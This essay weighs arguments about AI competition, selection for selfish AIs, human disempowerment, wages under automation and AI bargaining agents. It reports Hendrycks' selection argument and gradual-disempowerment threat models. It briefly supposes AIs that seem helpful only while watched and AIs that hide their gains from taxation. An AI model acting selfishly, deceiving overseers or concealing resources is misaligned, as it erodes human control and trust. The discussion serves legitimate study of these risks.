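Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects competition to work against people. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), he argues that evolution can happen outside biology, wherever things vary, their traits persist across generations, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems differ from one another, new models inherit much from old ones, and companies copy whichever succeed. Hendrycks concludes that over time the most common AIs will be those best at spreading, and that these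 are likely to be selfish.

A group of AIs that gave a tenth of its gains to people would grow more slowly than a group that put all its gains into growth. The table shows how long the selfish group would take to catch up with the generous one if it started with 1 per cent of all resources.

| Selfish group's growth | Generous group's growth | Time until they are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 9% a year | About 500 years |
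| 100% a year | 90% a year | About 90 years |
| 100% a month | 90% a month | About seven and a half years |

These figures are invented, but they show that even a small cost can matter if growth is fast enough. At present rates of economic growth, people would have centuries to notice the problem and respond, but if AI made growth very fast, they might have only a few years.

Millidge adds that AIs could drift away from human values even without selection. AIs that kept learning from one another would keep changing their opinions, and he thinks almost any random change would take them further from what people want. They might also share some parameters directly, as bacteria swap genes, so a harmful trait could spread among existing AIs within a single generation.

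Defenders of competition can reasonably reply that selection favours whatever succeeds in a particular environment, and people still control most of the environment in which AIs compete. People decide which models to buy and which to delete, much as dog breeders decided which puppies to keep. This should favour helpful AIs, though it also favours AIs that only seem helpful while people are watching. If a law made every AI pay people the same tenth of its gains, generous AIs would no longer be at a disadvantage to selfish ones. But somebody would have to collect this tax from AIs that might be able to hide their gains. Letting AIs compete without such rules would be the surest way to produce the selection for selfishness that Hendrycks fears.

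### The orangutan objection

A reader of *Gaming the Future* objected that voluntary cooperation has been great for humans but not for orangutans. People trade peacefully with one another while their farms and plantations replace the forests where orangutans live. Orangutans can do some things better than people, but nobody needs to hire them. The reader expects superhuman AIs to treat people similarly. The AIs could keep every promise to one another while gradually taking whatever people could not defend.

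The reader also doubts that people would benefit from the deals they did make. People often misjudge what is good for them, and a much cleverer trader could exploit this without lying or breaking a contract. A law against such deals would have to define what is good for people, and writing that definition would mean solving much of the alignment problem that voluntary cooperation was supposed to avoid.

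The book blames the mistreatment of animals on the lack of any system of consent between species. Orangutans never had a chance to negotiate with the first farmers, but people can set rules for AIs before building them. People can also own land, sign contracts and sue, which orangutans can't. Salib and Goldstein's proposal relies on these abilities and on people having something worth selling.

The history of the Cherokee suggests that these abilities may not be enough. The Cherokee farmed, traded, signed treaties with the United States and took their case to the Supreme Court. In 1832 the Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory, but in 1838 the federal government forced them out anyway. They understood the law and had it on their side, but they depended on a more powerful people to enforce it. The settlers were competing with one another for the land, and this rivalry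 did nothing to protect the Cherokee.

Hanson rejects the idea that people should see future AIs as competitors. In *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, a collection of short essays by Brin, Hanson, Godwin and others, he calls AIs our descendants and recommends indulging them. People have always expected their descendants to have different values, become more powerful and win conflicts with them. This is a reasonable answer to someone who merely dislikes the thought of AIs surpassing people, but it will not reassure someone who fears that AIs will kill him, because even parents who are happy for their children to surpass them don't expect their children to kill them.

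Orangutans have some protection they never had to bargain for, because some people care about them and have persuaded governments to set aside forests and ban hunting. Most people gave the matter little thought, so a fairly small minority was enough to save some of the animals, though many have still lost their forests. A few AIs might likewise protect people because they cared about them, while the other AIs gave up little. That would be a reason to work on AIs' values even if Hanson is right that law matters more.

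## Would people still take part if AI did most things better?

People might end up living among superhuman AIs like orangutans in a reserve, fed and protected but with no say in what happens outside, while the AIs invented things for one another. Toner thinks such a world would not be dynamic in any sense worth wanting. She borrows Bostrom's phrase "a Disneyland with no children" for a future that drops human agency altogether, which she says would be much easier to achieve than one in which people still mattered.

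### Does Postrel's book support Toner?

Toner admits that Postrel "doesn't write directly about this". Based on the book, though, Toner doubts that Postrel would celebrate a world where wealthy corporations competed and invented while most people could not take part.

Postrel defines dynamism as evolution through variation, feedback and adaptation. The definition does not mention people, so taken literally it would fit an economy of AIs that kept inventing after humans had died out. The rest of the book is more favourable to Toner. Its publisher, Simon & Schuster, describes it as an account of what "human betterment" depends on, and Postrel's main argument for leaving people free is that they know things about their own lives that nobody else does. A planner who never let them act on that knowledge could not find out what would make them better off.

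But this makes taking part valuable only as a means. If an AI came to know people's tastes better than they did, it could arrange pleasant lives for them without asking, and Hayek's point about scattered knowledge would be no objection. Anyone who still objected would have to value people's choices for their own sake. Postrel's sympathy for the hairdressers and fishers in her stories suggests that she does, but her argument doesn't require it. Toner has therefore added to the theory as well as interpreted it.

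Her addition also carries a risk for dynamists. A law reserving jobs for people might please stasists such as Jeremy Rifkin and would appear to support human participation, but it would also protect workers from better competitors, which Postrel opposes. Valuing participation is compatible with opposing such protection if agency means being able to take part, rather than keeping a particular job. A weaver who lost his trade to a power loom could still look for other work, go on strike, start a business or, eventually, vote. He would have lost much more if machines had also been better at everything else.

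### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists have a reason to expect that people would still have work if AI did most things better. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each should specialise in its comparative advantage, which is whatever it can produce by giving up the least of something else.

Suppose an AI can produce either 50 units of care or 100 units of software in an hour, while a person can produce either 2 units of care or 1 unit of software. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 2 units of software for each unit of care, while the person gives up only half a unit. If the person spends 25 hours producing 50 units of care, he frees the AI to spend an hour producing 100 units of software. He could have produced only 25 units of software himself in that time. Any payment between 25 and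 100 units of software therefore leaves both him and the AI's owner better off.

As long as AI time is limited, people will have something to sell, but they may not get much for it. If 25 hours of a person's work replace one AI hour, nobody will pay more for those 25 hours than an AI hour costs. At $1 per AI hour, that person can earn at most 4 cents an hour, or $80 for a working year of 2,000 hours.

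He might still live on this if other prices fell far enough. His 4 cents buys 2 units of care, as much as he can produce in an hour, and AI might make medicine and entertainment equally cheap. The main danger is the price of land and energy. If the owner of a data centre offers more for a field than a farmer could earn by growing wheat on it, food may become more expensive while software becomes almost free. American horses also had a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but farmers who had bought tractors did not keep horses to do it. The number of horses and mules in the country fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

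The person's wage depends on both the price of an AI hour and how much the AI gets done in it.

| Price of an AI hour | Care an AI produces in an hour | Most a person can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50 units | 4 cents |
| $1 | 500 units | 0.4 cents |
| $500 | 50 units | $20 |

An hour of AI work might cost $500 if computing power were scarce and drug companies, for example, were competing for it. A carer could then earn a decent wage, because an AI would be too expensive to use for his job. But a high price gives chipmakers a reason to build more chips, so the wage would last only while they couldn't keep up with demand.

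The 4-cent limit also depends on customers not caring who looks after them. Some patients might pay $20 an hour for a human nurse even if a machine were better. Such work could support many people, provided some customers own land, machines or something else that AI has not made worthless. People who owned nothing could pay one another for care, but as a group they would still have nothing to exchange for food grown by robots on somebody else's land.

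### What economists predict

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do all work and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too, and some supplementary work stays in human hands. Wages cannot exceed

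(value of a unit of computing) × (units of computing needed to replace the worker).

This generalises the 4-cent calculation. Wages stay above zero but stop rising with the economy, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Workers do not necessarily become poorer when their share of income falls. If the economy became 100 times larger while labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 1 per cent, total wages would rise by two thirds. Restrepo argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive market, they would join the AI economy only if it paid them at least as much.

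This argument works if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the workers also need land, they have to outbid the AI economy for it, and their zone may be unaffordable. Restrepo accepts this but expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy. He adds that the total of wages and rents would still rise, but a worker who pays rent may not benefit. Individual workers can also lose while the total rises. Someone paid a premium for a rare skill loses it once a machine can copy the skill, and this will happen suddenly if companies already have plenty of spare computing power.

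By one of Restrepo's comparisons, computing power is still very scarce. He estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. But a machine doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to replace a worker. A pocket calculator, for example, does sums with a tiny fraction of an accountant's brainpower. Wages may therefore fall long before computers match the total capacity of human brains.

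If most income goes to the owners of machines, it matters a great deal who they are. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel revive the economist Thomas Piketty's theory that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because a second hammer was no use without somebody to swing it. As the rich accumulated equipment, it earned them less and raised the wages of the people who used it. Robots that can use the equipment themselves would remove this check on inequality.

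Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and the poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly modest houses that would gain little from AI. Trammell and Patel think the coefficient for income could reach something like 0.95 after full automation. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment that makes their abundant labour more productive.

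In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise but considers a labour share of zero an extreme case. For labour's share to fall that far, new machines must keep earning more than the cost of replacing old ones and rewarding savers, however many machines already exist. Fast progress makes this harder, because a chip loses its value when a better one appears. He can imagine capital's share reaching 50, 60 or 70 per cent and settling there.

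Restrepo's model can't refute this because it assumes that computing power grows without limit, which is close to what Albrecht doubts. Still, if capital took 70 per cent of income, labour's share would be half what it is in the United States today. Workers would have less bargaining power even in the milder forecast, and none of these economists tries to calculate how much this would change a society.

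### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do try to describe the change. They include David Krueger, who wants a moratorium on the most advanced AI. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their society even if no AI ever plotted against them and each one did roughly what its owner asked. The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without people's work and thought.
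2. AI will replace much of that work and thought, because firms and governments that use it will outcompete those that don't.
3. As they come to need people less, these institutions will have less reason to serve them, and people will find them harder to steer.
4. Each institution that drifts away will help to pull the others with it.
5. People could therefore end up unable to influence their future or, in the worst case, to feed themselves.

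Wages make up about 60 per cent of American output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Thousands of strangers help supply a coffee drinker because he can pay, and he can usually pay because he earns money doing something useful. If AI did the work, more of the money would go to its owners, or even to the AIs themselves if they could own property, as some proposals for AI legal rights would allow. People might also give up on careers before AI could do the work. A student who expects AI to be a better radiologist in ten years may not train, which would give hospitals more reason to buy the AI.

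Culture has so far depended on people to spread it, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. AIs could pass on an idea that was bad for people without suffering the consequences. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the character with little prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

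States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that taxes its workers has a reason to educate them, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to an oil state that can buy off its elites and army and neglect everyone else. Such a state might keep holding elections for years after they stopped having much effect.

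Some versions of this future don't look like a disaster. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. For example, many Indigenous peoples in North America now have modern tools for making and sharing traditional art, but their cultures are marginal in the countries around them. Absolute disempowerment is worse because richer competitors leave people unable to secure land, energy or food.

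Checks and balances may not help much. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would solve the immediate problem of poverty. But citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed them, so they would have given up political protection to restore economic protection. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing all this.

### Would people let it happen?

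People would have time to notice a gradual decline, and they would have AIs to advise them. If those AIs were loyal and as capable as anyone else's, it seems odd that their owners would drift into helplessness. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption implies that they should be able to keep their share of influence.

But advice that is good for each person can be bad for the group if everyone follows it. A loyal AI may correctly tell the head of a law firm that she will go bankrupt unless she replaces her staff, because her competitors have replaced theirs. If every firm gets the same advice, the staff lose their jobs even though no AI betrayed its user. Loyal AIs could also help people negotiate a way out, and Trammell and Patel have some hope that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce. So there is reason to expect trouble even with loyal AI, but it is not inevitable.

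Critics can also question whether institutions serve only the people they need. Retired people produce little, yet politicians in most democracies compete for their votes. Norway found oil in 1969 and is still a democracy. These are good counterexamples to the idea that a state always neglects citizens whose money it doesn't need. They are weaker evidence about AI, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and every state so far, including Norway, has needed people to do work such as running hospitals, courts and armies.

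Trammell and Patel suggest that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. Just as people had to go to the gym to stay fit once machines took over physical work, a society might deliberately leave ordinary people enough destructive power to demand a say. The argument is logically sound but alarming. A released virus, unlike a strike, can't be called off, and few people would want their neighbours' political influence to rest on being able to release one.

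Several accounts of this kind also assume, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is weak because voters might stop AI's advance first. American voters already supported the Sanders and Casar bill by a wide margin in 2026, when most of them still had jobs. Competition between countries would make a halt harder to sustain, but people who expect a slow decline should not assume that nobody will resist it while resistance still works.

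### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had about a decade of experience with superhuman machines. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one in March 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 in "Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty" (2023). They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning.

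The professionals played significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that didn't appear in earlier recorded games, and these new moves were more closely associated with good play than new moves had been before. The programs seem to have helped players break some traditional habits. However, a player may have learned a "new" move from a program at home, so the results are better evidence that people kept learning than that they kept inventing.

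The Go professional Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, there would be an entity he could not defeat. Other professionals carried on because Go fans want to watch people play. A hospital that wants correct diagnoses has no similar reason to employ a doctor who is less accurate than an AI. Go should therefore encourage people who fear that superior machines will make human effort feel pointless, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone will pay for that effort.

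### When AI agents bargain for people

People might also take part through AI agents that act for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude trade their belongings. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting them again. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Most participants said they would do it again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

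Anthropic secretly ran two other versions in which each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when it sold an item and paid $2.45 less when it bought one. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

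The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of 28 people who had Opus in one version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Anthropic's choice of model therefore influenced the outcome more than the employees' instructions did.

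This was a small, friendly market among volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which makes both models and earns money when customers choose the better one. But the disadvantage would probably matter more in a market full of strangers trying to exploit it. Postrel's argument depends on dissatisfied customers taking their business elsewhere, which they can't do if they don't know they are losing.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a different weakness, found in a market that Microsoft simulated. AI agents for imaginary customers searched for Mexican restaurants and building contractors, whose own agents answered questions and made offers. The best models came close to the best possible results for customers, but only when the search system worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model tended to take the first offer it received, which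 made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better product.

In such a market, a restaurant would gain more by speeding up its agent than by improving its food. Businesses would still compete, but they would no longer learn what people wanted by doing so. Developers can probably reduce this particular bias, and real customers would at least taste the food. For now, though, someone who lets an agent choose for him may also lose some of the feedback that makes a market useful to him.

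### Who should own the machines?

Wide ownership of AI is the most direct remedy for low wages. Restrepo suggests either redistributing the gains through a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. Trammell and Patel prefer heavy, progressive taxes on capital, especially on large inheritances, with subsidies for small ones. They would also make it easier for small investors to buy into fast-growing private companies. Taxing land and natural resources would harm growth less, but they account for only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

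Capital is hard to tax because it can leave. A factory that needs no workers can go almost anywhere, perhaps even into international waters or space, so Trammell and Patel think a tax high enough to contain inequality would have to be global. Albrecht also objects that taxing capital while people still work with it would lower their wages, since they would have fewer machines to make them productive. This matters much less if the tax starts only after wages have lost most of their importance, but by then the people who owned nothing might not have the political power to impose it.

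People could share the income from AI without sharing control of it. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a fund that has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap. Alaskans could vote him out, and they had other income. People living entirely on such a dividend under a government that didn't need them would be in a much weaker position. Giving them voting shares would protect their agency better than sending them a cheque, though some would sell their shares, and a hostile government could confiscate the rest.

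Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine propose a broader programme in "The Intelligence Curse" (2025). The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of oil-rich governments to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine fear that AI will give companies and governments everywhere the same incentive. They want technical defences that make AI catastrophes less likely, so that nobody has an excuse to centralise control. They also want to spread AI that users control and that makes them more productive, and to strengthen democratic institutions before people lose their economic power.

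This fits dynamism better than a single AI project or a permanent ban would, because it gives many people the means to experiment. Its weakest part is the hope of keeping people economically useful. Trammell and Patel consider it hopeless to steer technology so that labour remains a bottleneck forever, and Restrepo's model supports their view. Steering it that way for a decade or two might still be worthwhile, since workers whom companies still need can bargain for shares and legal protections that would outlast their jobs.

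Personal agents would also vary in quality. Project Deal suggests that even if everyone had a cheap agent, the poor would be at a disadvantage to people with better ones, and might never find out. Publishing independent comparisons of agents would help customers notice the difference, and a government could subsidise good agents as it subsidises legal aid. Users would also need some assurance that an agent was working for them and not for the company that made it. An open-weight agent would give them more control, if it were good enough to compete.

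### An aim without a fixed end state

All these remedies assume some idea of where society should go, which is awkward for dynamists. *Progress and Its Enemies* stresses that the evolutionary processes Postrel admires have no known destination. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tries to describe an aim that doesn't require a known destination. A viatopia is a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like.

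MacAskill looks for things that would be useful whatever people later decided to aim for, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid wars. He would also keep many futures possible and help people reflect on what they value. He rejects utopianism because every generation has been confidently wrong about the perfect society. He also rejects simply fixing the most urgent problem and then the next, because superhuman AI may cause many huge problems at once and people will need some way to choose among them.

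This is less stasist than the single-project "theories of victory" that Toner criticises. But MacAskill wants viatopia's structures to be hard to overturn, and a dynamist would ask who designs them and how people could correct mistakes. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with his life but can keep his options open by getting a good education. A teenager without money of his own, however, has options that depend on whoever supports him, and MacAskill's provisional list does not mention economic power.
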